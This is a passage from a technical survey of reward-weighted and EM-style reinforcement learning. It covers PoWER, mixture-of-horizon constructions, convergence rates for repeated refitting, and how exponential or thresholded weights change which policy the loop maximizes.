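In many problems, rewards arrive throughout a run. Weighting each run by its total return still satisfies the bound on J, but it gives actions credit for rewards that arrived before them. If the lever player got 10 for entering the room, weighting by total return would slow her learning just as adding 10 to both payoffs did. Weighting by only the rewards that came after the pull would avoid this.

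Kober and Peters leave out the earlier rewards because an action cannot cause a reward that precedes it. The terms they drop average to zero in the gradient at the current policy, but a refit takes a larger step, and the two weightings lead to different policies, as the lever example shows. The guarantee for weights that count only later rewards therefore needs a separate argument.

Toussaint and Storkey supply one by turning a sum of rewards into a single success. Scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and imagine that a bell ends the run at a random time T, with probability (1−γ)γ^T. Only the reward at that moment counts, and it gives the probability that the run is a success. The overall chance of success is then

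Σ_T (1−γ) · γ^T · E[r_T] = (1−γ) · J(π),

where r_T is the reward at time T and J is the discounted expected return. Maximizing one is the same as maximizing the other, and everything derived above for terminal rewards applies. The technical name for this construction is a *mixture of finite-time MDPs*. For a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, each stopping time gets the same probability.

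A run with rewards of 1, 0 and 1 at its three steps counts as three runs in the mixture, one stopping after each action. The runs that stop after the first and third actions succeed, and the one that stops after the second fails. The first action is part of both successful runs, but the third is part of only one. Each action therefore gets credit for its immediate reward and all later ones. Averaging over runs gives the weight Q_k(s,a), so the update is again π_k · Q_k/V_k, and the bound on J holds in full.

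Toussaint and Storkey assumed that the planner knows the dynamics. Their E-step runs forwards once to find the probability of being in each state after t steps, and backwards once to find the probability of a reward with a given number of steps to go. These two passes cover every stopping time. For the M-step, they derived the update above, but in their experiments they used a greedier one that always takes the action with the highest Q. With exact values, this makes the algorithm equivalent to policy iteration, a classical planning method.

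Toussaint and Storkey tested their planner on a maze of 100 by 100 squares in which one move in five went astray at random and the walls were traps. In the squares it was likely to visit, the planner found the same policy as two standard methods, with fewer evaluations of the transition probabilities. Toussaint and Storkey warn against making too much of this saving, because it came from knowing the starting square and ignoring squares that did not matter, and the standard methods could do something similar.

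*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning as Mixture Learning* (Vlassis and Toussaint, 2009) adapted the idea to a learner that does not know the dynamics and has only sampled runs. A direct translation would draw a stopping time, run the policy until then and use only the last reward. This is correct, but it wastes all the earlier rewards, and Vlassis and Toussaint found that it needs an unrealistic amount of data.

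Their alternative draws a maximum length T with probability (1−δ)δ^T, where δ is between γ and 1. It then treats every opening stretch of the run as a separate run and multiplies the reward at step t by a weight proportional to (γ/δ)^t. The run reaches step t with probability δ^t, and δ^t · (γ/δ)^t = γ^t, so on average each reward counts in proportion to γ^t, as the discount requires.

In a small test problem, the learner moved along a chain of states, and the environment swapped its chosen action for the other one 20% of the time. With 50 runs per round, the algorithm found the best policy in all five trials. With ten runs per round, it often settled on a worse one. Vlassis and Toussaint describe these worse policies as local maxima, but the two cases differed in sample size, so sampling error must have played a part. The update accounts for luck correctly only when lucky outcomes appear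 in the sample at roughly their true frequency, and in ten runs a poor action may do well by chance.

### PoWER

Kober and Peters used the trajectory-level derivation to build a learning algorithm for robots, *Policy learning by Weighting Exploration with the Returns* (PoWER). Its policy is linear, like Peters and Schaal's, but the description φ can also depend on the time step. Peters and Schaal's independent noise on each command works poorly over a long movement. The effects of the noise on successive commands tend to average out, the updates become more erratic as the number of steps grows, and the jerky commands can damage the robot.

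PoWER adds the noise to the parameters instead:

a_t = (θ + ε_t)ᵀ φ(s_t,t).

The size of the disturbance now depends on the state. Vlassis, Toussaint and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Model-free Robot Control by a Monte Carlo EM Algorithm*, showed that PoWER is the special case of the horizon mixture in which all runs have the same length. With one parameter, its M-step is

θ_new = θ + Σ Q_it · ε_it / Σ Q_it,

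where the sums run over all runs i and steps t, ε_it is the noise at that step, and Q_it is the total reward from that step to the end of the run. The parameter moves by the reward-weighted average of the noise. If three one-step attempts used noise of −1, 0 and 1 and earned 1, 2 and 5, the parameter would rise by (−1 + 5)/8 = 0.5. The engineer does not have to choose a step size, which can be hard to set in gradient methods.

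Some attempts go well because of a helpful gust of wind or a favourable bounce, and refitting gives the noise in their actions too much weight. Such luck is as likely to accompany noise in one direction as in the other, so its effect cancels out over many attempts, though it may not over only a few.

Kober and Peters tested PoWER on a real robot arm, a Barrett WAM, which learned to play ball-in-a-cup by swinging a ball on a string and catching it in a cup. A person first guided the arm through the movement, the robot learned to imitate it, and PoWER then improved the result until the robot could perform the task. On simulated and real benchmark problems, PoWER did better than several policy-gradient methods and an extended version of RWR. Since PoWER and RWR are both EM methods, PoWER's advantage over RWR probably comes largely from how it explores. The human demonstration also gave the algorithm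 a good starting point, so these results don't show that it can discover such a movement from scratch.

Vlassis and colleagues compared PoWER with their version, which draws the length of each run at random. In one test, a simulated robot started at position 1 and had to come to rest at position 0 despite random disturbances to its motion. It received a reward of 1 at each step on which its position and velocity were together within 0.1 of the target, and nothing otherwise. Both algorithms used 50 runs per round. PoWER's runs all lasted 80 steps, a length Vlassis and colleagues chose to suit it. Runs in their version averaged about 100 steps and varied widely in length.

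The version with random lengths achieved the higher return. Vlassis and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the reward. A poor controller needs long runs to reach the target, while a good one needs only a few steps, so no single length suits both. The comparison was not quite even, because they scored both methods on the discounted return, with γ = 0.95, while PoWER was maximizing the undiscounted sum over its 80 steps. In a second test on a simulated hovering helicopter, they set PoWER's run length to 50 steps after some tuning. The average reward for both methods stayed between about 0.813 and 0.817 over ten rounds, which is too narrow a range to show much about either.

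## Does repeated refitting reach the best policy, and how fast?

An exact refit never lowers the expected return. That alone does not guarantee that repeated refitting reaches the best policy, or that it improves quickly enough to be useful.

### The size of one step

The lever player's gain from a refit was the variance of her payoffs divided by their mean. Russo extends this calculation to every state of a larger problem. He defines the *action-influence* of a state as

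I(s) = Var(Q_k(s,a)) / V_k(s)²,

where the variance is over the actions that the policy π_k takes in s. This is the square of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It is large when the choice of action changes the chance of success by a large fraction, and zero when all the actions that the policy takes have the same Q.

Two other quantities turn out to equal it. One is the relative improvement, meaning the gain from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards, as a fraction of V_k(s). The other is the size of the policy change, measured by the *chi-squared divergence*:

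χ²(π_{k+1} ‖ π_k) = Σ_a π_k(a|s) · [π_{k+1}(a|s)/π_k(a|s) − 1]².

Like the KL divergence, this is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It averages the squares of the relative changes in probability, while the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios.

The proof starts from the fact that a refit multiplies the probability of each action by Q/V. The relative change in that probability is therefore (Q − V)/V, and the average of its square is Var(Q)/V². The lever formula, with Q in place of the payoff, gives a one-step gain of Var(Q)/V. Dividing this by V gives the relative gain, which is also Var(Q)/V².

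For the coin-tossing commuter in a jam, Q is 0.1 or 0.3 and V is 0.2, so the action-influence is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. The refit therefore raises the value of the jam state by 25%, from 0.2 to 0.25. At the front door, Q is 0.6 or 0.8 and V is 0.7. The variance is again 0.01, but the action-influence is 0.01/0.49 ≈ 0.02, because the same difference in Q is smaller relative to V when success is likely.

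A state's value rises by at least as much as the action-influence implies, because later choices improve too. At the commuter's front door, the action-influence implies a gain of 2%, but the true gain is 3.6%.

Russo also adds up the action-influence over all the states a successful run visits. Multiplying this total by J gives a first-order estimate of the gain, which assumes the new policy visits states as often as the old one did. For the commuter, the estimate is 0.0268 and the true gain is 0.025. The estimate is slightly too high because the commuter drives less under the refitted policy, so she meets fewer jams in which to use her improved judgement.

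The identity suggests a way to check training progress without running the new policy and scoring the results, which can take a lot of resources. The chi-squared divergence requires only the old and new policies' action probabilities at states from saved successful runs. If the policies barely differ at those states, an exact refit has gained almost nothing. The check is less reliable for a neural network, which can also change by fitting noise, with no gain. Russo leaves open how well the check works in large-scale training.

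### A trust region the data sets

Many reinforcement learning methods choose the new policy by maximizing an estimated gain within a *trust region*, which limits how far the policy can move from the old one. They need this limit because the estimate uses the old policy's Q-values and visit frequencies, which become less accurate as the policy changes. The engineer usually has to choose the region's size.

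Russo proves that success conditioning solves a problem of this kind exactly. The refitted policy has the largest first-order gain of all policies whose chi-squared divergence from the old one is at most the action-influence. With several states, the limit applies to the divergence summed over states, with each state weighted by how often successful runs visit it.

In a single state, the gain from any new policy π is the average, under the old policy π_k, of (π/π_k − 1) · (Q − V). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of Q. It reaches that limit when the relative changes in probability, π/π_k − 1, are proportional to Q − V, as they are after a refit.

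The shape of the region also affects whether an update can drop an action completely. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. This divergence becomes infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to an action that the old one took, so TRPO can never drop an action completely. The chi-squared divergence can stay finite when an action is dropped. For example, if the old policy chooses equally between two levers and one never pays, a single refit drops that lever, and the chi-squared divergence is 1.

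Some other methods limit the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the new policy to the old. This also lets the new policy drop actions, but it allows much larger increases in the probability of rare actions than a chi-squared limit does. If the old policy takes an action with small probability δ and the limit is fixed, the new policy can raise that probability to the order of 1/log(1/δ) under the KL limit, but only to the order of √δ under the chi-squared limit. When δ is one in a million and each divergence is limited to 1, the new probability can reach almost 10% under the KL limit and 0.1% under the chi-squared limit.

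An actual refit can change the policy even less, because the limit on the change is not fixed. Suppose the rare action always succeeds and every other action succeeds half the time. The action-influence is then only about one in a million, because the policy almost never takes the better action. Each refit doubles that action's odds, so the first raises its probability from one in a million to two in a million, and reaching an even chance takes 20 refits.

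### Near-equal options

Russo illustrates the weakness of this caution with two levers that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. A player who pulls them equally often succeeds half the time. After one exact refit, she pulls the better lever with probability 0.505, and her success rate rises to 0.50005. Her best possible rate is 0.505, so the refit closes 1% of the gap. A player who knew the two success probabilities this precisely would switch to the better lever entirely.

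Repeated refitting does lead her to the best policy. Each refit multiplies the odds of pulling the better lever by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so she needs about 230 exact refits before she pulls it 99% of the time. With real samples, progress would also be erratic. If she made 1,000 pulls per round, chance alone would typically shift the better lever's share of the successes by about two percentage points, compared with the half-point shift from an exact refit.

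The number of refits depends on the ratio of the success rates, not their difference. If the levers succeeded with probabilities 0.005 and 0.015, the difference would still be 0.01, but the ratio would be 3 and five refits would be enough. For a given difference, exact refitting therefore separates good actions from bad in the fewest refits when success is rare, which is also when successful samples are hardest to collect.

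### Early refits can move the wrong way

With a single choice, the best action gains probability at every refit because its payoff is always above the average. When one choice leads to another, some refits may not raise the best action's probability.

Suppose a player first chooses left or right. Left succeeds with probability 0.5. Right leads to a second choice, between a good action that succeeds with probability 0.9 and a bad one that never does. The best policy is to go right and take the good action. But if the player starts by choosing at random at both points, going right succeeds with probability only 0.45, so the first refit makes her more likely to go left.

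| Refits | Probability of left | Probability of right | Probability of the good action | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 1 | 0.689 |
| 2 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 1 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.255 | 0.745 | 1 | 0.798 |

After the first refit, she also always takes the good action, because the bad one never appears among her successes. Going right is now worth 0.9, and every later refit multiplies the odds that she goes right by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Her expected return rises at every refit. Even the refit that moved her first choice in the wrong direction was an improvement, given how badly she was handling the second choice at the time.

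The detour can last longer if the bad action succeeds with probability 0.3 instead of never, and the player starts by taking the good action only one time in a hundred. Going right is then worth 0.306 at first. Each refit triples the odds of the good action, but going right is still worth less than 0.5 until the fourth refit. By then, the probability of going right has fallen from 0.5 to 0.19, and it does not rise above 0.5 until the eighth refit.

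Refitting leaves any policy that always takes the same action in each state unchanged, however bad that policy is, because its successes contain no other actions to imitate. Steady improvement alone does not rule out repeated refitting converging to one of these bad policies. For example, the probability of going right might have shrunk towards zero if the second choice had taken too long to improve. Russo raises this possibility as the main obstacle to a convergence proof.

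### Why the loop cannot settle on a worse policy

Štrupl and colleagues rule this out for RWR with exact values. Their argument has four steps.

1. The values V_k(s) and Q_k(s,a) never fall from one round to the next. They also cannot rise for ever, because rewards are bounded and discounting keeps the sums finite. They therefore approach limits, V_∞(s) and Q_∞(s,a).
2. Take an action b that is best in state s according to Q_∞, and an action a that is worse. Each refit multiplies the ratio of their probabilities, π_k(a|s)/π_k(b|s), by Q_k(s,a)/Q_k(s,b). Once the values are close enough to their limits, this factor stays below some number smaller than 1. The ratio then shrinks geometrically, and all the probability ends up on actions that are best according to Q_∞.
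3. V_k(s) is the average of Q_k(s,a) over the policy's actions. In the limit, the policy takes only the best ones, so V_∞(s) is the maximum of Q_∞(s,a).
4. Q_∞(s,a) is still the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Combining this with step 3 gives

V_∞(s) = max_a [R(s,a) + γ · Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) · V_∞(s')],

where R(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. This is *Bellman's optimality equation*. With discounting, it has only one solution, the values of the best policy, so the loop must have reached them.

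By this argument, the odds of going right always recover in the two-step example. The good action keeps gaining on the bad one until going right is worth more than 0.5. From then on, every refit multiplies the odds of going right by more than a fixed factor greater than 1. The odds may have fallen far by then, but they are still above zero, so repeated multiplication brings them back.

The proof assumes that every reward is positive and that the first policy gives every action a positive probability in every state. It also assumes that the learner has the exact value functions V and Q and can set its policy freely in each state, which excludes neural networks and other approximate fits. The theorem also covers continuous states and actions, as in robotics, if they lie within a closed, bounded range and the rewards, dynamics and starting policy vary smoothly enough.

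Adding a constant to every reward to meet the first condition slows learning, as it did for the levers, and slows it more when runs are long. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every Q.

Štrupl and colleagues demonstrated the theorem on a grid divided into four rooms. An agent had to travel from the top left corner to the bottom right, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0.001 for every other step. Averaged over 100 random starting policies, the values converged smoothly to those of the best policy. The agent computed Q and V exactly from the known dynamics before each update, so the demonstration does not test learning from samples.

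In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) derive finite-sample guarantees on the expected reward of language models trained repeatedly on their own verified answers. In their analysis, a better model's answers pass verification more often, so each round yields more training data, but the improvement eventually levels off.

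### Success-or-failure rewards and missing actions

The requirement of positive rewards excludes the most common form of success conditioning, in which failure gets zero reward and no reward arrives before the end. Brun and Sun's theorem covers this case because it allows zero rewards. It also covers undiscounted problems if every policy has finite values that are the only solution of its Bellman equations. One sufficient condition is that, under every policy, a run from any starting state can end.

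They also drop the requirement that the first policy tries every action. The loop then converges to the best policy that uses only actions the first policy sometimes takes. If the first policy never takes a good action at one state, the loop can also rule out good actions at earlier states. If the player in the two-step example started with a policy that never took the good action, going right would never succeed, and the first refit would eliminate it. She would then always go left, with an expected return of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

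Their proof uses a shorter argument than the one with four steps. For a single choice, let V* be the payoff of the best action, D its probability under the first policy, and V_j the average payoff after j refits. Each refit multiplies the probability of the best action by V*/V_j. A probability cannot exceed 1, so

D · (V*/V_0) · (V*/V_1) · … · (V*/V_k) ≤ 1.

If the average payoff stayed below V* by a fixed percentage, the left-hand side would grow without limit. The average must therefore approach V*. With several states, the same reasoning shows that the value of each state approaches the highest Q among its supported actions, which again leads to Bellman's optimality equation.

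### How many refits a single choice needs

The inequality also gives a count. The average payoff never falls, so V_k is the largest of V_0, …, V_k, and replacing them all with V_k gives

V_k ≥ V* · D^{1/(k+1)}.

If payoffs are at most 1, log(1/D)/ε refits are therefore enough to bring the average payoff within ε of the best. This bound depends on the starting probability only through its logarithm, so it is only about 20 times larger for a best action that starts at one in a million than for one that starts at one half. In practice, the player would also have to sample the action at least once, which would take about a million tries.

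Brun and Sun prove a second bound that is better for small ε. Let E be the ratio of the best payoff to the second-best. The average payoff is then within ε of the best after

log[(1 − D)/(D · ε)] / log E

refits. The number grows in proportion to log(1/ε), so each further decimal place of accuracy costs the same number of refits. This is called *linear convergence*.

For Russo's two levers, pulling the better one 99% of the time puts the success rate within 0.0001 of the best. This takes about 230 refits, compared with upper limits of 461 from the second bound and 6,931 from the first. When the best options are even closer, the second bound becomes very large because log E is close to zero. The first bound is then more useful because near ties don't increase it. Failing to separate two options with almost equal success rates barely lowers the overall success rate.

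Near ties are unavoidable when actions are continuous. Štrupl and colleagues give the example of an action a between 0 and 1, with a payoff of 1 + a, and a policy that starts by choosing uniformly. The best action is 1, but actions just below it have nearly the same payoff. After k refits, the average payoff falls short of the maximum by about 2/k, so reducing the shortfall tenfold takes about ten times as many refits. With two actions that have payoffs of 1 and 2, the shortfall roughly halves at each refit. After ten refits, it is about 0.001 with two actions and 0.17 with the continuous range.

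### How many refits a sequence of choices needs

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Štrupl and colleagues prove that convergence is eventually linear. The rate depends on λ, the largest ratio, across all states, of the second-best action's value to the best action's value under the best policy. The error is eventually bounded by a constant times α^k, where

α = 2λ / (0.9 + 1.1λ).

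For two actions that pay 1 and 2, λ is 0.5 and α is 0.69, so the bound shrinks by 31% per refit, while the true error halves. Because this example converges only linearly, no general guarantee can be better than linear.

The rate applies only eventually, once the Q-values are close enough to their limits to rank the actions correctly. Brun and Sun point out that the theorem does not establish how many refits this takes. In the longer version of the two-step example, the first few refits all favoured the wrong action, and a proof has to allow for many such runs, one after another.

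Brun and Sun bound the whole process by comparing it with *value iteration*, a planning method that repeatedly updates each state's value to that of its best action, using the current values of the states that follow. With a discount factor γ, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Brun and Sun divide the refits into blocks, each long enough to approximate one pass.

Later blocks have to be longer because an action that is best by the latest values may have lost probability in every earlier block, as going right did, and the current block must reverse all of those losses. In the proof's worst case, each block is longer than the one before by a constant factor. The number of blocks grows like log(1/ε), so the total number of refits grows like a power of 1/ε.

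When values are at most 1 and γ is at least one third, their bound is

(2 · log(1/π_min) / (1 − γ)) · (1/ε)^p,

with

p = 1 + log[4γ / (Φ²(1 − γ))] / log[2/(1 + γ)].

Here π_min is the smallest non-zero probability that the first policy gives to any action. Φ measures how good the first policy is, using the value of the best action under that policy in the state where that value is lowest.

The exponent p can be very large. With Φ = 0.5, it is about 10.6 when γ = 0.5 and about 98 when γ = 0.9. In the second case, the bound allows for more than 10^98 refits to get within 0.1 of the best value. This is no use for planning a training run. The bound shows only that the number of refits needed is finite and can be calculated from the starting policy and the discount.

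The bound is probably very loose. Brun and Sun note that as γ approaches zero and the problem becomes a single choice, their formula gives a count of order 1/ε, although they have proved log(1/ε) for that case. The eventual linear rate also suggests that the bound is loose. In any one finite problem that meets the conditions of Štrupl and colleagues, the count must eventually grow like log(1/ε) as ε gets smaller, so a large power of 1/ε can describe at most the early rounds. It is unknown how long those rounds can last in the worst case.

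Gradient methods can also be very slow in the worst case. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, study gradient ascent on a *softmax* policy, which computes action probabilities by exponentiating a score for each action. They construct problems where the number of steps it needs grows extremely fast as γ approaches 1, even with exact gradients and a favourable start. This is stronger evidence of slowness than the large exponent in Brun and Sun's bound for refitting, which is only an upper limit on the number of steps refitting takes.

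### What the faster methods need

Planning methods are much faster in theory. Value iteration needs on the order of log(1/ε) passes. So does *policy iteration*, which computes Q for the current policy, switches to the best action in every state, and repeats. Under some conditions, policy iteration needs only about log(log(1/ε)) rounds.

In the original two-step example, policy iteration finds the best policy in two rounds. In the first, it switches to left and to the good action. Going right is then worth 0.9, so in the second round it switches to right. Refitting takes nine rounds to reach a policy that goes right 99% of the time.

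This speed depends on knowing the value of actions that the policy no longer takes. After the first round of policy iteration, the player always goes left. If she knows the dynamics, she can still calculate that going right has become worthwhile. If she can estimate Q only from runs of her current policy, she has no new runs that go right, so she stays at an expected return of 0.5. A refit would have left her going right on 47% of her runs, so she would have discovered that going right now yields 0.9.

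Brun and Sun regard the slowness as partly an advantage. Every action with some chance of success keeps a positive probability after any finite number of exact refits, so with enough samples the learner can continue estimating its value. TRPO also changes the policy gradually and keeps some randomness in it, and some variants have a proven bound of order 1/ε², but the engineer has to tune them. An exact refit has no step size to tune, because the spread of the Q-values determines how far the policy moves.

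## What does the loop maximize when rewards are transformed or thresholded?

The convergence theorems assume that the learner weights each action by the return that followed it. In practice, learners often exponentiate the return, which lets them handle negative rewards, or keep only the runs that score above a threshold. An exact refit still improves some objective every time, but that objective may no longer be the expected return.

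### The expected-weight rule

Write w(R) for the weight that the learner gives to a run with return R, where w is any function that is never negative. The proof that a refit cannot lower the average reward relies on only two facts about the reward: it is not negative, and the learner used it as the weight. With w(R) in place of R, the same proof gives

E[w(R)] under π_{k+1} ≥ E[w(R)] under π_k.

An exact refit never lowers the expected weight. In a problem with a single decision, repeated refitting converges to the option with the highest expected weight among those the initial policy sometimes chooses.

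This option also has the highest expected return if w is linear, with w(R) = cR + d and c > 0. The expected weight is then c · J(π) + d, which ranks policies in the same order as J(π). A large d slows learning, as it did for the levers. The constant has to be added to the total return, because adding it to the reward at every step favours long runs when runs vary in length.

When the return can only be 0 or 1, any sensible weight is a linear function of it, because a straight line passes through any two points. The courier choosing between the road and the bridge would still end up on the road if he used e^R as his weight. A success would count e ≈ 2.72 and a failure 1, so each refit would multiply the odds of taking the road by 1.38 instead of 2.5. When returns take three or more values, a curved weight can change which policy is best.

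### One choice under four weights

Suppose a player chooses between two options. Option A always pays 5. Option B pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so it pays 4 on average. She starts by choosing each option half the time, which gives an average payoff of 4.5. We assume that choices and payoffs occur in exact proportion to their probabilities.

| Weight | Probability of A after one refit | Probability of A after ten refits | Average payoff after ten refits |
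|---|---|---|---|
| The return | 0.556 | 0.903 | 4.90 |
| 1 if the return is 10, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Exponential of each sampled return, η = 1 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 4.00 |
| Exponential of each option's mean return, η = 1 | 0.731 | 1.000 | 5.00 |

When she weights runs by their return, each refit multiplies the odds of choosing A by 5/4. If she instead keeps only the runs that paid 10, a single refit eliminates A, the better option, because none of those runs came from A. Her average payoff falls from 4.5 to 4. The expected weight, which is now the chance of getting 10, still rises as the rule guarantees, from 0.2 to 0.4.

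Under the third weighting, exp(R/η) with η = 1, each run of A has a weight of e⁵ ≈ 148. A run of B has a weight of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 when it wins and 1 when it loses, for an average of 8,811. After one refit, the probability of B is 8,811/(8,811 + 148), or 0.983.

A higher temperature flattens the weight. A has the higher expected weight when

e^{5/η} > 0.4 · e^{10/η} + 0.6.

With x = e^{5/η}, this becomes 0.4x² − x + 0.6 < 0, which holds when x is between 1 and 1.5. Since η is positive, x is always above 1, so A wins when x is below 1.5. This happens when 5/η is below log 1.5, or η is above about 12.3.

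Above that temperature, the loop finds the right option, but slowly. It is fastest at η ≈ 24.7, where each refit multiplies the odds of A by about 1.02. The player then needs about 225 refits to choose A 99% of the time, compared with 21 when she weights by the return itself. At high temperatures, exp(R/η) is close to 1 + R/η, so the exponential weight behaves like the return plus a large constant.

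The fourth weight averages each option's payoffs first and exponentiates the result. A gets weight e^{5/η} and B gets e^{4/η}, so A wins at every temperature. The third weight uses the same function and temperature, and differs only in exponentiating each payoff before averaging.

### Risk-seeking exponential utility

Exponential weights are popular partly because they are positive even when rewards are negative, and because adding a constant to every return multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which doesn't change the fit. However, the scale of the rewards now matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving η.

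An economist would describe a learner who maximizes the average of exp(R/η) as having an exponential utility function. One way to see what it implies is to ask which certain payoff has the same expected weight as a gamble. The answer is

η · log E[exp(R/η)],

the *entropic risk measure*. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) traces its use in Markov decision processes to Howard and Matheson in 1972. At η = 1, option B has the same expected weight as a certain payoff of 9.08, more than twice its mean. At η = 12.3 the equivalent payoff is 5, and as η grows it approaches 4.

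For large η, the measure is approximately

E[R] + Var(R)/(2η).

Ito and Kashima (2024) give this expansion for costs in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, with a parameter that can make the controller seek or avoid risk. An exponential weight on returns always adds a bonus for variance. Option B has a variance of 24, so its bonus is about 12/η, which makes up for B's lower mean when η is below about 12, close to the exact figure of 12.3. The player runs the loop because she doesn't know how the options differ in mean and variance, and she would need to know both differences to choose a safe temperature in advance.

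At low temperatures, even very rare large rewards can dominate the refit. An option that gives a reward of 20 one time in a thousand averages only 0.02, but at η = 1 its expected weight is about 485,000, far above B's 8,811. With a finite sample, the refit would also depend heavily on whether the sample included one of these rare rewards.

Concave weights have the opposite bias. With √R as the weight, gamble B, which averages 4, has the same expected weight as a certain payoff of 1.6, so the loop would favor a certain payoff of 2 over B.

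Some algorithms, including Peters and Schaal's, adjust the temperature as they learn, so the guarantee in each round covers only the weight used in that round. A loop that started at η = 20 would move towards A, and if η later fell to 5, it would turn back towards B. *Efficient Stochastic Optimal Control through Approximate Bayesian Input Inference* (2021) describes a planning method whose M-step also re-estimates the sharpness of the weight. The sharpness rises as the average cost falls, so the controller becomes more risk-seeking as its performance improves.

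### The trajectory posterior in control as inference

The same preference for gambles appears in the exact form of control as inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to each step of a run, which says whether that step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is the exponential of the reward r(s_t,a_t). If every action is equally likely beforehand, conditioning on a yes at every step gives

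p(τ | all steps optimal) ∝ p(s₀) · Π_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) · exp(Σ_t r(s_t,a_t)).

The E-step computes this distribution over runs when the policy is uniform and the weight is exp(R). One refit with exponential weights on sampled returns therefore gives the policy that Levine obtains from exact inference. That policy picks B over A 98.3% of the time.

Levine computes this policy backwards from the end of the run, using "soft" values that take the place of V and Q:

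Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp(V_soft(s'))].

The average over the next state s' comes after the exponential, so one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the version with a temperature η, where the last term is η · log E[exp(V_soft(s')/η)], and describes the resulting optimism as an artifact of exact inference.

Levine's explanation is that the calculation treats the agent as having some control over the dynamics, at a price. The log term equals the highest value of

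E[V_soft(s')] − KL(P′ ‖ P)

over all alternative dynamics P′, with the expectation taken under P′. At η = 1, the best alternative for option B raises its chance of paying 10 from 0.4 to 0.9999. The average payoff becomes almost 10 and the KL penalty is 0.92, which leaves the 9.08 found above. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the same error as assuming that the next state will "conspire" to bring about good outcomes.

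The alternative dynamics here are the posterior dynamics. A refit weighted by the return discards them when it samples again from the real environment. A refit with exponential weights also samples again, but it still ends up choosing B, because B has the higher average of exp(R) under the true dynamics. Fresh samples correct false beliefs about how often B is rewarded, but they don't remove the optimism that the exponential weight introduces.

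When Levine holds the dynamics fixed, as the practical versions of control as inference do, the backward calculation uses r(s,a) + E[V_soft(s')], which averages over chance outcomes before exponentiating. In the example, this calculation gives A a probability of 0.731, the same probability as one refit with exponential weights on mean returns. Maximum a posteriori policy optimization also exponentiates estimated Q-values, not sampled returns.

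It was less clear what the policy from exact inference maximizes when the dynamics are random. Ito and Kashima answer this with a family of control problems that reward the policy for staying random, with a single parameter that sets how risk is treated. The parameter is zero in Levine's version with fixed dynamics. Positive values make the optimal policy risk-averse, and negative values make it risk-seeking. The policy from exact inference is the limit as the parameter falls to −1, the lower end of its range. If the dynamics are deterministic, the same policy is optimal for every value.

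### Which transformations leave the best policy unchanged?

Peters and Schaal based their use of an exponential weight on a broader claim. As Štrupl and colleagues report it, a transformation u(r) does not alter the optimal solution if it is positive and strictly increasing and its integral from zero to infinity is constant. But applying an increasing function to payoffs can change which of two averages is larger, even though it preserves the order of the individual payoffs.

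The counterexample from Štrupl and colleagues has two levers. The first always pays 1. The second pays 2 one time in three and otherwise nothing, so it averages 2/3. The transformation is u(r) = 3^r, an exponential weight with η ≈ 0.91. It changes the first lever's payoff to 3 and the second's to 9 one time in three and 1 otherwise, so the second lever now has the higher average, 11/3. If the player starts by pulling both levers equally often, one refit raises the second lever's share of pulls to 0.55 and lowers the average untransformed payoff from 0.833 to 0.817.

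This example does not meet the condition about the integral, and no example could, because a positive, increasing function has an infinite integral from zero to infinity. But Peters and Schaal's rewards were penalties, never above zero, and an exponential has a finite integral over the negative numbers. Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the counterexample turns them all into penalties and divides every weight by nine. The second lever still wins, so the claim fails in that setting too.

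It does hold when each action in a state always earns the same return, because there is then nothing to average and the action with the highest return also has the highest weight. Peters and Schaal's penalty depended only on the command and the state of the arm, which may be why the transformation did no visible harm in their experiments. Štrupl and colleagues allow only linear transformations in their proof.

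### Turning a return into a success

Success conditioning needs each run to count as a success or a failure, but many tasks give a score instead. Russo describes a way to convert scores without changing the objective, which is to scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1 and then label each run a success with probability equal to its scaled return. Any policy's chance of success then equals its expected scaled return, so all the guarantees for success conditioning carry over.

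The player can divide each payoff by 10 and use the result as the probability of keeping that run. She tosses a fair coin for every run of A and keeps the run on heads. She keeps every run of B that paid 10 and none that paid 0. She therefore keeps 50% of the runs of A and 40% of the runs of B, and the refitted probability of A is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, the same as when she weighted by the return. This method adds some noise because she discards runs that weighting would have used. Scaling from a lower bound well below the smallest actual payoff would also slow her learning, as adding a constant does.

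### Thresholds as proxies

A more common approach is to call a run a success if its return exceeds some threshold. Russo treats this as a *proxy*, a success criterion that stands in for the true objective. Another example of a proxy is an imperfect checker of a language model's answers. He derives a formula for how much refitting to a proxy improves the true objective.

Let Q and V be the true values under the old policy, and Q̃ and Ṽ the chances of meeting the proxy criterion. The refit multiplies the probability of each action by Q̃/Ṽ. If the player follows the new policy for one step, her true expected return therefore changes by Cov(Q, Q̃)/Ṽ, where Cov is the covariance over the old policy's actions. A refit to the true objective would gain Var(Q)/V. Dividing the first by the second gives

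gain from proxy / gain from true objective = √(Ĩ / I) · Corr(Q, Q̃).

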